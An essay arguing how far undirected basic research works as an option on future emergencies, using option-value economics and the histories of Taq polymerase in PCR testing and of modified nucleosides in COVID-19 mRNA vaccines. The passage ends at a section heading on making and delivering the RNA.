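# Undirected basic research as an option on future emergencies

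## The argument and the idea of option value

Undirected basic research is funded to understand something, with no application named in the grant. Its results have sometimes been used, years or decades later, to respond to an emergency that nobody had in mind when the work began. The usual examples are the heat-stable enzymes behind PCR testing, the chemically modified RNA in COVID-19 vaccines and the stabilized coronavirus spike protein. Cases like these support the argument that spending public money on knowledge with no known use is like buying an option on future emergencies. The argument is also relevant to AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, because its supporters ask for money now to address dangers whose form and timing are uncertain.

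In finance, an option is the right, without the obligation, to buy something later at a price agreed today. The buyer pays a premium for that right and exercises the option by paying the agreed price if the purchase later looks worthwhile. Otherwise, the buyer loses only the premium. When research is treated as an option, the premium is what a society spends on research before any emergency. The exercise cost is what it must still spend during the emergency, on things like trials and factories, to turn that research into a response. The option expires when the earlier work can no longer help, because the emergency has passed or the knowledge is obsolete or lost. Option value, in the broad sense, is the value of being able to act later, once one knows whether action is needed, without committing now.

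### The case for a broad stock of knowledge

Emergencies often take forms that no planner foresaw. Responding to one takes knowledge, and some of that knowledge takes decades to build, so it is too late to start funding it once the emergency begins. Nobody can tell beforehand which knowledge will matter. A society that funds only research with a visible use will therefore lack the knowledge whose use it failed to foresee. Since research costs little compared with a pandemic or a war, the society should fund a broad stock of knowledge, accept that most of it will never be used in an emergency, and judge the spending by the whole stock instead of item by item.

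The best-known statement of this case comes from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the US government's scientific work during the Second World War. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked how the country could carry the wartime effort into peacetime. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) answered that basic research is "scientific capital" and that government should pay for more of it. His main example was medicine. The US Army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second. In the full text, reissued by the National Science Foundation as NSF (2023), Bush argued that the wartime advances in medicine were possible only because of a "large backlog of scientific data" from earlier basic research.

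Later writers have applied that sentence more broadly than Bush did. He wrote it about medicine, but a 2020 essay in The New Atlantis applies it to computers, radar and the atomic bomb. Bush made a different point about radar, that many of the leaders in developing it had spent the years before the war studying the atomic nucleus. They brought their training more than any particular finding. A stock of knowledge therefore includes people who can move to a problem that nobody foresaw. This strengthens the case for breadth in research but makes it harder to trace a response back to a particular grant.

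Bush thought it statistically certain that some fraction of basic research would prove highly useful, but impossible to predict the result of any single investigation. Medical discoveries, in the words of the NSF text, had often come from "remote and unexpected sources". He argued that basic research needed public money because it is essentially noncommercial. Industry would eagerly apply new knowledge but would not pay enough to create it. The programme he proposed would cost about 10 million dollars at the outset and perhaps 50 million a year after five years. In its report on the plan, Time put US spending on wartime research in 1944 at 720 million dollars.

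The same magazine reported a stronger version of the argument, in which the war had used up the backlog and left the country close to scientific bankruptcy. This is literally wrong, since applying a finding does not use it up, but the war did reduce the supply of new findings and new scientists. Bush acknowledged that most war research applied existing knowledge, and he estimated that the war had kept about 150,000 people from earning bachelor's degrees in science and technology. He also did not think a backlog was enough to meet an emergency. He wrote that penicillin reached the troops in time because the government coordinated and supported its development, which took a fraction of the time it would otherwise have needed.

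*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) offers a formal model that bears on how broad the stock of knowledge should be. It places questions along a line and assumes that neighbouring questions have similar answers, so each known answer improves guesses about the questions near it. A decision-maker who suddenly faces a new question is well placed if known answers lie close on either side. The benefit of a discovery first rises and then falls with its distance from what is already known, because a very close discovery adds little and a very distant one leaves a wide gap in which guesses remain poor. Distant discoveries can still be worthwhile in the long run, because they guide later researchers into the gap, but only if the funder is patient and the cost of research is neither very low nor very high. The result is a reason to prefer a stock of well-spaced findings to one scattered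 at random, and to care about what lies next to a finding as well as the finding itself.

### Undirected, use-inspired and mission-directed research

Bush described basic research as work "performed without thought of practical ends". Official statistics still use a similar test. The *Frascati Manual* (2015), the OECD's handbook for measuring research, defines basic research as work done primarily to acquire new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view".

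The political scientist Donald Stokes objected in *Completing the Bush Model* that this wording merges two separate questions, whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researcher has a use in mind. For Louis Pasteur's mature work, the answer to both was yes. He wanted a fundamental understanding of microbes so that he could deal with anthrax in sheep, cholera in chickens, spoiled wine and rabies in people. A single line from basic to applied would have to place Pasteur at both ends, so Stokes replaced it with a square divided into four quadrants. Niels Bohr, who worked towards a model of the atom with no immediate use in mind, represents pure basic research. Thomas Edison, who noted a strange current in a heated vacuum bulb and went straight on with commercial lighting, represents pure applied research. Pasteur's quadrant holds research that pursues both understanding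 and use, and it gave Stokes the title of his 1997 book, *Pasteur's Quadrant*.

Stokes also criticized the "linear model", in which basic research leads to applied research, then development, then production. Influence often runs the other way, from technology to basic research. Irving Langmuir, for example, won a Nobel Prize for working out the physics of surfaces that scientists first observed in General Electric's electronic components.

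Three definitions follow from this dispute. Undirected basic research has no application named in the grant. Use-inspired research seeks basic understanding of a problem chosen because solving it would be useful. In its statistical guidance, the European Commission makes nearly the same distinction between "pure" basic research and "oriented" basic research, which its funders expect to yield a broad base of knowledge for solving problems. Mission-directed research, such as wartime penicillin development, aims to produce a named product or to meet a named threat.

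These definitions classify research by the terms of its funding, which may differ from a scientist's private motive. Stokes recounts that a *Fortune* reporter at a 1948 meeting of the American Physical Society found that the Office of Naval Research had funded the work in 80 percent of the papers, though the physicists may have had different reasons from the navy's for doing it. The definitions matter for the option argument because each kind of research supports a different policy. If the knowledge that resolved an emergency came from people studying a recognized disease, the case shows the value of understanding known problems early, but it gives little support to the claim that society should fund research with no problem in view.

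### Two meanings of option value

Economists use "option value" for two distinct ideas, and the argument about research uses both. The older one comes from Burton Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964). Weisbrod imagined a privately owned park with a unique attraction, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park. The owner charges each visitor the most they would pay and still cannot cover the costs. By the usual test of efficiency the park should close, but some people who have never visited would pay to keep the possibility of visiting, and the owner cannot charge them. If they would pay enough in total, a public subsidy makes sense, even though some of them will never go. Weisbrod's other examples were hospitals and urban transit.

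*The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980), a review of the debate that followed, concluded that this kind of value is significant only under four conditions. People must be uncertain whether they will ever want the good, they must be unable to store it, it must have no good substitute, and restarting production must be extremely expensive. Published findings fit these conditions badly because a library can store them at almost no cost, but trained teams and working laboratories fit much better. Weisbrod's reasoning therefore supports maintaining research capacity more strongly than it supports accumulating papers.

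The condition about substitutes came from Long's 1967 critical reply to Weisbrod. Long also suspected double counting, and called option value the "unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", meaning the benefit buyers get beyond the price they pay. Advocates risk this double counting when they add option value to an estimate of what research is worth. If the estimate already includes every possible future use, weighted by its probability, there is little left to add except an adjustment for people's dislike of risk. Economists now agree that this adjustment can be negative as well as positive, according to Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

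The newer idea, quasi-option value, is the gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published on the same effect that year. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD work on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government can keep or permanently convert to farmland. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the forest will become clear only in the next period. In the chapter's illustration, keeping the forest for good is worth 320 in total if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Keeping it at first and converting it later is worth 140 in either case. A government that waits can keep a valuable forest and convert an ordinary one, which is worth 230 on average at even odds. Committing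 today to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average.

Fisher sets out the general rule. Let *a* be the later benefit of preserving and *b* the later benefit of developing, both uncertain today, and let E stand for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The value of being able to choose later is

E[max(*a*, *b*)] − max(E[*a*], E[*b*]) ≥ 0

The left-hand term is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, and the term subtracted from it is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference can never be negative, because someone who learns the facts can always make the same choice as before and will sometimes make a better one. This does not depend on risk aversion. Option value arises only when the outcome is uncertain, at least one choice is irreversible, and waiting brings information. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing when nothing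 can be learned.

The owner of a forest keeps the option open by leaving the trees alone, but an option on research does not exist until somebody pays for it, and that payment is irreversible. Quasi-option value can therefore count against early research, since a funder who waits may learn which emergency is coming and then spend on the right work. The OECD chapter describes the same tradeoff in climate policy, where postponing controls avoids unrecoverable costs but allows warming that may also be irreversible. Waiting to fund research uses up time, and the argument for paying early depends on how much that time would have been worth.

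Economists have long applied such reasoning to research aimed at a product. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, built a model in which the funder can review a project at every stage using the latest information. A first stage can then be worth funding even if the project will probably stop there. Vonortas and Desai (2007), in *'Real options' framework to assess public research investments*, treat public research strategies as chains of options and hold that the method extends "in principle" to basic research. The qualification is serious because pricing an option requires some idea of its possible payoffs and their likelihood, and funders know least about both when research is undirected.

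Roope, Candio and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons from the pandemic on the value of research infrastructure*, apply the idea to the COVID-19 pandemic, using the example of the Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, a partnership between the university and its hospitals with about £114 million of public money for 2017 to 2022. The centre supported researchers working on the Oxford vaccine and on RECOVERY, the trial which found that the cheap drug dexamethasone cut deaths among severely ill patients by up to a third. Unlike grants for specific studies, which generally cannot change purpose, the centre's funding was flexible, so research groups could redirect resources and run pilot studies while they applied for dedicated money.

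The International Monetary Fund expected the pandemic to reduce world output by 11 trillion US dollars over 2020 and 2021, or roughly 15 billion a day. Roope and colleagues reason that if the centre brought an effective vaccine forward by one day, the gain could be as much as 15 billion dollars, more than a hundred times the centre's five-year budget. They present the one day as an illustration and do not estimate the time actually saved. They concede that a delay in Oxford might have sped up work on other vaccines, but doubt that it would have produced more research on treatments.

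The calculation takes the pandemic as given, but a funder in 2017 would have had to multiply the gain by the chance of one. If that chance was one in a hundred, a day saved would be worth 150 million dollars, about what the centre cost. The return would still be good if the centre saved more than a day, though much smaller than the calculation suggests. Because the centre exists to turn laboratory findings into clinical practice, its record is evidence for flexible capacity close to the point of use, but only weak evidence about undirected research.

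### A worked example

Suppose that research costs 1 now, and that developing the result into something usable costs 10 later. With probability 0.05 an emergency comes in which the finished product is worth 100. Otherwise it is worth nothing. A funder who commits to both stages at the start can expect

0.05 × 100 − 1 − 10 = −6

A funder who pays for the research and develops the result only if the emergency comes can expect

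0.05 × (100 − 10) − 1 = 3.5

The table adds two further plans: doing nothing, and leaving both stages until the emergency.

| Plan | Emergency (5%) | No emergency (95%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to both stages now | +89 | −11 | −6 |
| Research now, develop only if needed | +89 | −1 | +3.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave both stages until the emergency, if there is time | +89 | 0 | +4.45 |

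The top two plans differ by 9.5 because one of them saves the development cost of 10 in the 95 percent of cases where nobody needs the product. Once the research exists, choosing after the facts are in is worth 4.5 on average, while the best choice made blind is to develop nothing, which is worth 0. By Fisher's formula, the option is therefore worth 4.5, and the funder pays a premium of 1 for it. The net value of 3.5 already includes the option value, so adding it again would be the double counting that Long complained of.

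This result depends on several assumptions. The cheap stage has to come first. If the research cost 10 and the development 1, the flexible plan would lose 5.05, barely better than committing to everything. Development also has to work fast enough once the emergency has begun. If the delay brought the product's worth below 30, the early research would no longer pay for itself. The emergency can be quite unlikely, since the plan breaks even at a probability of about 1.1 percent.

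The bottom row of the table weakens the case for early research. If scientists could do the research just as well during the emergency, waiting would be better, because the funder would pay nothing in the years without one. The premium buys only time, so early research wins in this example only if starting late would bring the product's worth below 81, either because people die in the meantime or because the research cannot be hurried. The earlier research would also add nothing on balance if the response could achieve a net benefit of 70 without it, through a partial substitute such as another vaccine or an older drug.

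The example also assumes that the research will be what the emergency requires. If the chance of that is one in ten, the average falls from a gain of 3.5 to a loss of 0.55. The break-even chance is about 22 percent, far more than anyone could claim for a typical undirected project and a particular emergency. Defenders of undirected research can fairly answer that such a project might help in many emergencies, and in ordinary life, so its many small chances add up. Whether they add up to enough is an empirical question that famous successes cannot settle. Judging research funding by its successes because nobody remembers the failures is survivorship bias, and the error is larger when returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects yield most of the benefit.

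The option is also worth less if the knowledge expires. If the 5 percent chance is spread evenly over twenty years, but the knowledge stays usable for only five of them because the team disperses or the samples spoil, the chance that the research is still useful when the emergency arrives drops to 1.25 percent. The expected gain then falls from 3.5 to about 0.1.

### Four questions for every case

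In real cases the probabilities are unknown, but each part of the calculation corresponds to a question that historical evidence can help answer.

1. Why did somebody fund the research? The grant, the funder's purpose and the date show whether the work was undirected, use-inspired or mission-directed, and so which policy a success would support.
2. What did the people responding to the crisis use? It may have been a finding, a method, a material or a trained team, and it may have been only a small part of what later accounts give the research credit for.
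3. What else did they need? The answer gives the exercise cost, and with it the investments without which the earlier research would have stayed on the shelf.
4. What would have happened without the earlier research? This is the counterfactual. Somebody else might have made the discovery a year later, a substitute might have served nearly as well, or the response might have failed, and the value of having paid early is the difference between that outcome and what actually happened.

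## Heat-stable polymerase: from a hot spring to the COVID-19 test

PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. Laboratories used it in 2020 to find traces of the coronavirus on nasal swabs. Most PCR relies on Taq polymerase, an enzyme from a bacterium that biologists discovered while studying life in hot springs. Of the usual examples of undirected research that later proved useful, this discovery has the best claim to have begun as undirected research, and defenders of such research often cite it. LaFee (2025) reports in *Hud Freeze and the discovery that changed the world* that Nature listed the bacterium among seven basic-science discoveries that changed the world.

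### A bacterium with no known use

Thomas Brock, a microbiologist at Indiana University, stopped at Yellowstone National Park during a long drive in 1964 and came across a ranger's talk beside a hot pool full of algae. He wondered how anything could thrive there. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave him a three-year grant to study the springs, according to the agency's own account by Bates, *Biotechnology sector materializes from Yellowstone hot springs*. Brock had started his career looking for antibiotics at a drug company but left that work. "Everything I ever did was basic," he says in a profile by Devitt (2013), *Decades on, bacterium's discovery feted as paragon of basic science*.

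On 5 September 1966 Brock's group took a sample from Mushroom Spring. That autumn Brock paid an undergraduate, Hudson Freeze, two dollars an hour to culture samples at different temperatures (Koerth-Baker, 2017, *From a Pink Squiggle to the Human Genome Project*). Freeze found long strings of an unknown bacterium. Brock and Freeze named it in *Thermus aquaticus gen. n. and sp. n., a Nonsporulating Extreme Thermophile* (1969) and reported that it grows best at 70 °C and can grow at up to 79 °C.

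Earlier microbiologists probably missed *Thermus* because they incubated their samples at 55 °C, where it grows too slowly to compete, and used rich nutrient broths that inhibit it. Once Brock and Freeze changed both, they could easily isolate new strains, even from hot tap water far from any spring. The only application they proposed was that the organism might be a good indicator of thermal pollution. This appears in the discussion section of their paper, which the biodiversity database GBIF reproduces in *Thermus aquaticus Brock & Freeze 1969*. Visitors from Procter & Gamble asked about other uses, perhaps in detergent, but Freeze did not expect the discovery to amount to anything.

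This closely fits the definition of undirected research. Brock also credited the US Atomic Energy Commission, an agency with practical missions, in a 2017 piece for the Pleasant Valley Conservancy. Neither funder was paying for a way to copy DNA.

Brock and Freeze then deposited three strains, including the original one, YT-1, in the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit repository that supplies microbes to researchers for little or no money. The deposit cost little and kept the organism from being lost when the grant ended and the student graduated. In 1976 Chien, Edgar and Trela purified the organism's DNA polymerase, the enzyme that builds a new strand of DNA along an existing one. *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology* (Ishino and Ishino, 2014) describes this as Chien's master's project and adds that nobody foresaw how famous the enzyme would become. Kaledin and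 colleagues purified a polymerase from the same strain in 1980, according to a patent reproduced on USPTO.report.

### How PCR works

The two strands of a DNA molecule carry matching sequences, so each can serve as a template for rebuilding the other. PCR repeats a cycle of three steps.

1. Heating: at about 95 °C the two strands come apart.
2. Primer binding: as the mixture cools, short pieces of synthetic DNA called primers attach to the separated strands, one at each end of the target.
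3. Copying: polymerase extends each primer along its strand, so that one double-stranded target becomes two.

Every new strand contains a binding site for the other primer, so the copies become templates in the next cycle. If the reaction starts with *N*₀ molecules and a fraction *e* of them is copied successfully in each cycle, then after *n* cycles there are

*N* = *N*₀ × (1 + *e*)ⁿ

With perfect copying, *e* is 1 and the number of copies doubles every cycle. Ten cycles give about a thousand copies of each starting molecule, twenty about a million, and thirty 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Kary Mullis, the chemist who invented PCR, recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Polymerase Chain Reaction*, that he did this calculation on a scrap of paper after stopping his car on a California highway (Mullis, 1993).

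Only DNA doubles in this way. The coronavirus stores its genes as RNA, so a COVID-19 test first needs a different enzyme, reverse transcriptase, to copy the RNA into DNA.

### PCR before Taq

Mullis had the idea in 1983 while working at Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company. In his first experiment, that September, he tried to avoid the cycles. He boiled human DNA with primers, let it cool, added polymerase and left the tube at 37 °C overnight, hoping that the strands would keep separating by themselves. The experiment produced no visible result. He first succeeded on 16 December, with a short target from a purified ring of bacterial DNA, but he had to add fresh polymerase after every round of heating.

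The early Cetus work used the Klenow fragment, part of a polymerase from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The heat that separates DNA strands also destroys this enzyme. *Specific Enzymatic Amplification of DNA In Vitro* (Mullis, Faloona and colleagues, 1986) gives the procedure for human DNA: heat the tube to 95 °C for two minutes, cool it to 30 °C for two minutes, add a new dose of enzyme, wait two minutes and repeat. At 25 cycles, a hundred samples would need 2,500 additions of enzyme. Norman Arnheim, who worked on the method at Cetus, told Koerth-Baker that the process was "excruciatingly painful".

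The low temperature caused a second problem. At 37 °C or below, primers also stick to sequences that match them imperfectly, and the enzyme then copies the wrong DNA. In an interview with Spahich in *A Not-So-Simple Idea*, Henry Erlich, who led the Cetus team, estimated that only about 1 percent of the DNA in the tube was the intended target. Late in 1984 the team used a radioactive probe to detect the target among the other DNA. Mullis and colleagues also describe a second round of copying, with primers inside the first pair, that produced only the target. By 1985 the Cetus group had published a way of diagnosing sickle cell anaemia by PCR, but it had not yet published any PCR with Taq.

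David Gelfand and Susanne Stoffel had purified Taq at Cetus by June 1986 to solve both problems, according to Paul Rabinow's *Making PCR*, as quoted in a medical bibliography's entry on Chien's 1976 paper, *Deoxyribonucleic acid polymerase from the extreme thermophile Thermus aquaticus*. Cetus prepared the enzyme from YT-1, the strain Brock had deposited, using a modified version of the paper's procedure. Researchers could now put all the reagents into a tube, close it and leave a machine to change the temperature.

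Saiki, Mullis and colleagues (1988), in *Primer-Directed Enzymatic Amplification of DNA with a Thermostable DNA Polymerase*, compared the two enzymes on a human gene.

| | Klenow fragment | Taq polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh enzyme every cycle | Yes | No |
| Copying temperature | 37 °C | About 70 °C |
| Amplification after 20 cycles | 280,000-fold | 280,000-fold |
| Amplification after 30 cycles | 2.2 million-fold | 8.9 million-fold |
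| Length of target copied readily | About 250 base pairs | Up to about 2,000 |
| Errors per base per cycle | 8 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 |

The two enzymes amplified DNA equally well for the first 20 cycles. Neither came near a billionfold increase in 30 cycles, because there was eventually too much DNA for the available enzyme to copy. Taq made more copying errors, but these matter little in a test for whether a sequence is present. Its great advantage was that it worked at a temperature where badly matched primers fall off, so most of what it copied was the target.

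That made PCR far more sensitive. Saiki and colleagues diluted the gene until 15 samples should have held an average of 0.3 copies each, then ran 60 cycles. They expected about four samples to give a signal, and nine did. The excess suggests that the dilution was slightly off, but the copies were still so scarce that most positive samples must have started with a single copy of the gene among the DNA of some 150,000 cells. A test for early infection needs this sensitivity.

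### Would PCR have become practical without Yellowstone?

Mullis's lecture and the early Cetus protocols show that PCR first worked without Taq, but three popular accounts say or imply otherwise. The Golden Goose Award's *Thermus Aquaticus* (2013) says Mullis exploited Taq to create PCR in 1983. The award honors odd-sounding federal research that proved valuable. *The Yellowstone Microbe That Changed the World*, an article on the WyoHistory website, says he could never have invented PCR without Brock and Freeze. Bates, writing for the agency that funded Brock, says Cetus isolated the enzyme in 1976 and Mullis built PCR around it. The error exaggerates the importance of Brock's grant, because Taq greatly improved PCR but was not a precondition for it. A group that promotes basic research commissioned Koerth-Baker's article, but she avoids the error and writes that PCR does not strictly need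 *T. aquaticus*.

The question is therefore how long PCR would otherwise have stayed slow and unreliable. Cetus would probably have found another heat-stable enzyme fairly soon. Ishino and Ishino observe that anyone who saw the first version of PCR could easily imagine how such an enzyme would improve it. A Japanese laboratory had reported a polymerase from a related bacterium, *Thermus thermophilus*, in a 1974 conference abstract, two years before Chien's paper, and that enzyme later became a commercial PCR product too. In the 1990s researchers developed polymerases from other heat-loving microbes, including one from *Pyrococcus furiosus* that tolerates more heat than Taq and copies more accurately, though more slowly. The bacterium that makes Taq was also easy to find for anyone who used the right temperature and a thin broth.

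However, these alternatives may owe something to Brock's work, which started much of the worldwide study of life in extreme heat. Before it, researchers had little reason to incubate anything at 70 °C. The polymerases of the heat-tolerant *Bacillus* species they already knew are not stable enough for PCR. If nobody had taken up the subject after 1966, Cetus would have had to discover that organisms lived in extreme heat before it could look for their enzymes.

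Cetus took two and a half years to get from the first successful PCR to purified Taq, even though the strain was in a public collection and a purification method was in print. According to a related patent at the Canadian Intellectual Property Office, New England Biolabs had even sold a *T. aquaticus* polymerase without realizing that it lost activity in storage. A reasonable guess is that Cetus would have needed a few more years without Brock's work, and a decade is possible. John Sninsky at Cetus quickly adapted PCR to measure HIV in patients. During such a delay, PCR would still have needed fresh enzyme every cycle, which would have made it poorly suited to HIV testing during the AIDS epidemic.

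The delay would have mattered much less for COVID-19. Taq was purified more than thirty years before the pandemic, so even with a ten-year setback, PCR would have been in routine use well before 2020. Medicine and biology would have learned less with PCR by then, which might have weakened the pandemic response. But the Yellowstone grant, viewed as an option on future emergencies, probably helped most directly with AIDS.

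### What COVID-19 testing drew on in 2020

Cetus and its partner Perkin-Elmer exercised the option in the 1980s by developing the enzyme, the kits and the machines. Hoffmann-La Roche later paid about 300 million dollars for the rights to PCR. From then on, routine purchases by hospitals, research laboratories and forensic services kept the technology in use. The laboratories that tested for COVID-19 bought their polymerase from suppliers, who had long since moved the Taq gene into *E. coli* and no longer needed to grow the hot-spring bacterium. These laboratories already had PCR machines and trained staff.

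With all this in place, designing a test took days. Chinese scientists released the genome of the new virus on 11 January 2020, and on 13 January the World Health Organization published a test protocol from Christian Drosten's group at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The group had no sample of the new virus, so it relied on its knowledge of related coronaviruses and checked the test against the SARS virus of 2003. That part of the response came from research on a recognized threat, so the research was use-inspired or mission-directed.

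The United States then lost weeks for reasons unrelated to the enzyme. Its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test, received emergency authorization on 4 February and began shipping kits to state laboratories. Within days, many of those laboratories got positive signals from samples that contained no virus. CDC scientists later traced the fault to two of the kit's components, one contaminated with synthetic viral DNA and the other badly designed. The method is so sensitive that it can detect a single molecule of contamination. Until the end of February, federal rules barred most other laboratories from using their own tests without prior authorization. On 26 February the CDC told state laboratories they could leave out the badly designed component, and three days later the Food and Drug Administration let other qualified laboratories start using their own tests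 while it reviewed them.

South Korea had the same chemistry and fared much better. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, it had set up a procedure for authorizing tests quickly in an emergency. It approved a commercial kit on 4 February, the same day the United States authorized the CDC test, and by early March it was testing more than 10,000 people a day. That month, American laboratories were short of swabs and the kits used to extract RNA from them, so many could not run the tests that regulators had by then allowed.

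## Modified nucleosides and the mRNA vaccines

Two of the first and most effective COVID-19 vaccines, from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, consist of messenger RNA (mRNA) in a coat of fat. In nature, mRNA carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that build proteins. The vaccine's mRNA carries instructions for a stabilized form of the coronavirus spike, so the recipient's cells make the spike and the immune system produces antibodies against it. RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block called nucleosides. In both vaccines, a chemically similar nucleoside replaces one of the four, uridine. The idea came from Katalin Karikó, a biochemist, and Drew Weissman, an immunologist, at the University of Pennsylvania. Their work, like Taq, is now a standard example of curiosity-driven science that proved useful, but Karikó and Weissman, unlike Brock, had a use in mind.

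### Why injected mRNA causes inflammation

Making older vaccines requires large cell cultures to grow viruses or proteins. mRNA can be made without cells, and manufacturers need only change its sequence to target a new virus. Researchers first tested mRNA vaccines in mice in the early 1990s, according to the Nobel Assembly's *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023), the scientific background to Karikó and Weissman's Nobel Prize. Most of the field preferred DNA, which is more stable, and later preferred engineered viruses.

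Besides being fragile, mRNA from outside the body triggers the body's defences against viruses. Many viruses carry their genes as RNA, and human cells have receptors that detect it. Toll-like receptor 3 (TLR3) responds to double-stranded RNA, which viruses produce as they multiply, while TLR7 and TLR8 respond to single-stranded RNA. Once RNA activates these receptors, the cell releases cytokines, signalling molecules that cause inflammation. Another sensor, protein kinase R, blocks the cell's protein production. Injected mRNA can therefore make the patient feverish and sore while yielding little of the protein it encodes.

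Karikó and Weissman ran into this problem while loading mRNA for an HIV protein into dendritic cells, which capture foreign material and present pieces of it to the immune system's T cells. In 2000 they reported that the loaded cells stimulated T cells in a dish. The RNA also activated the dendritic cells. This seemed an advantage at first, because active dendritic cells are better at priming T cells, and the drawbacks became clear only later. Transfer RNA (tRNA), the short RNA that delivers amino acids for protein building, did not activate the immune system, which offered a clue to the solution. According to *Innovation in the 21st century*, an account of Karikó's career, she suspected that the reason was tRNA's many chemically modified nucleosides.

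### The 2005 experiment

Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues (2005), in *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors*, first compared how human dendritic cells respond to different natural RNAs. They added each kind to the cells with a lipid to carry it inside, and measured the cytokine TNF-α eight hours later. RNA from bacteria provoked a strong response, as did RNA from mitochondria, the parts of human cells that descend from bacteria. Most mammalian RNA provoked a weak response, and mammalian tRNA provoked no detectable response. The more modified nucleosides an RNA contained, the less it stimulated the cells. Up to a quarter of the nucleosides in mammalian tRNA are modified, compared with none in bacterial mRNA.

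This was only a correlation, since natural RNAs differ in many other ways. The team therefore made RNAs with the same sequence and length that differed only in whether and how they were modified. They used T7 RNA polymerase, an enzyme that builds RNA in a test tube by copying a DNA template, and replaced one or two of the four building blocks with modified versions. They then tested the RNAs on human kidney cells engineered to carry a single type of receptor, and on dendritic cells, including some purified directly from blood.

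| Modified nucleoside | Replaces | TLR3 | TLR7 and TLR8 | Dendritic cells from blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudouridine | Uridine | Response remains | Little or none | Little or none |
| 5-methyluridine | Uridine | Response remains | Little or none | Little or none |
| 2-thiouridine | Uridine | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| 5-methylcytidine | Cytidine | Response remains | Little or none | Response remains |
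| N6-methyladenosine | Adenosine | Little or none | Little or none | Response remains |

In dendritic cells from blood, only replacing uridine with a modified form suppressed the immune response. RNA containing both N6-methyladenosine and pseudouridine on the same strand provoked no response, but a mixture of two RNAs, each with one of the modifications, provoked a strong one. The team inferred that these cells have another RNA sensor, which RNA with modified uridine does not trigger. In laboratory-grown dendritic cells, modifying three to six of an RNA's 1,571 nucleosides measurably reduced the TNF-α response, and modifying 14 to 29 halved it.

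Pseudouridine contains the same atoms as uridine in a slightly different arrangement, so the RNA still encodes the same protein. According to a recent review, *RNA-triggered innate immunity*, pseudouridine hinders the enzymes that cut RNA into the fragments TLR7 and TLR8 detect, and also prevents RNA from binding to those receptors directly.

An mRNA vaccine also needs cells to make enough protein. *Incorporation of pseudouridine into mRNA yields superior nonimmunogenic vector* (2008) reported that mRNA with pseudouridine produced more protein than ordinary mRNA in mammalian cells, in cell extracts and in mice given it intravenously. In 2010 Karikó, Weissman and colleagues traced part of the gain to weaker activation of protein kinase R. Later work found that a variant, N1-methylpseudouridine, worked even better, and both mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 use it in place of every uridine.

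### Who paid, and for what purpose

Karikó wanted to use mRNA as a drug that would make patients' cells produce a protein the patients needed. One of Weissman's major goals was an HIV vaccine. According to his university profile (Penn Medicine, *Drew Weissman*), the project started with mRNA as a way to load dendritic cells for a vaccine, then expanded to include basic studies of how RNA provokes the immune system. The practical goal came first and the basic question grew out of it, which is the reverse of the order in the linear model that Stokes criticized.

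The funding was similarly mixed. The 2005 paper acknowledges three grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. One came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases after review by a panel on AIDS research, and paid $396,250 in fiscal year 2003, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. Its stated aims were to understand how dendritic cells process proteins encoded by RNA and to establish proof of concept against HIV. The applicants also hoped the work might help vaccine development in general. The grant was still running in 2009, under an HIV vaccine panel and with nearly the same annual budget.

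Karikó struggled for funding, but the NIH did pay for the decisive experiment. The Nobel Assembly says that she had difficulty convincing funders in the early 1990s. *Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?*, a history from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says that the NIH and others refused proposals for the pair's work and that leading journals rejected the 2005 paper as an "incremental improvement". The most likely explanation for the NIH's mixed response is that reviewers doubted mRNA as a treatment but accepted research on it as part of the search for an HIV vaccine. Eli Gilboa, who had used mRNA to treat tumours in mice, met similar doubts nine years later, in 2005, when the dean of Duke University's medical school refused him further money.

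Karikó's research was use-inspired, which places it in Pasteur's quadrant. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate who studies how cells make proteins, wrote in Newsday that it began "in pursuit of pure knowledge". He was wrong about both her purpose and the grant's. The 2005 paper does address a basic question, how the immune system distinguishes the body's own RNA from foreign RNA, and mentions the design of therapeutic RNA only as one of several possible uses. But the funder chose the subject because of AIDS.

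In *The mRNA vaccine revolution is the dividend from decades of basic science*, Casadevall (2021) makes the more defensible claim that nobody could have predicted which of thousands of papers on RNA, lipids and viruses would matter in a pandemic. He calls continued investment in basic science "humanity's best insurance policy". He is right that the use was unforeseen. There is still no HIV vaccine, so the grant missed its most ambitious target, but the research it funded helped against a virus that nobody knew about when the grant began. Research can have unexpected uses even when its funder has a definite use in mind, so this success is weak evidence for undirected work.

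Karikó and Weissman drew on undirected basic research. Biochemists discovered pseudouridine in 1951 and later catalogued about a hundred modified nucleosides, often without knowing what the modifications did. Without that catalogue, Karikó and Weissman's team would not have known what to test in 2005.

### Making the RNA and getting it into cells

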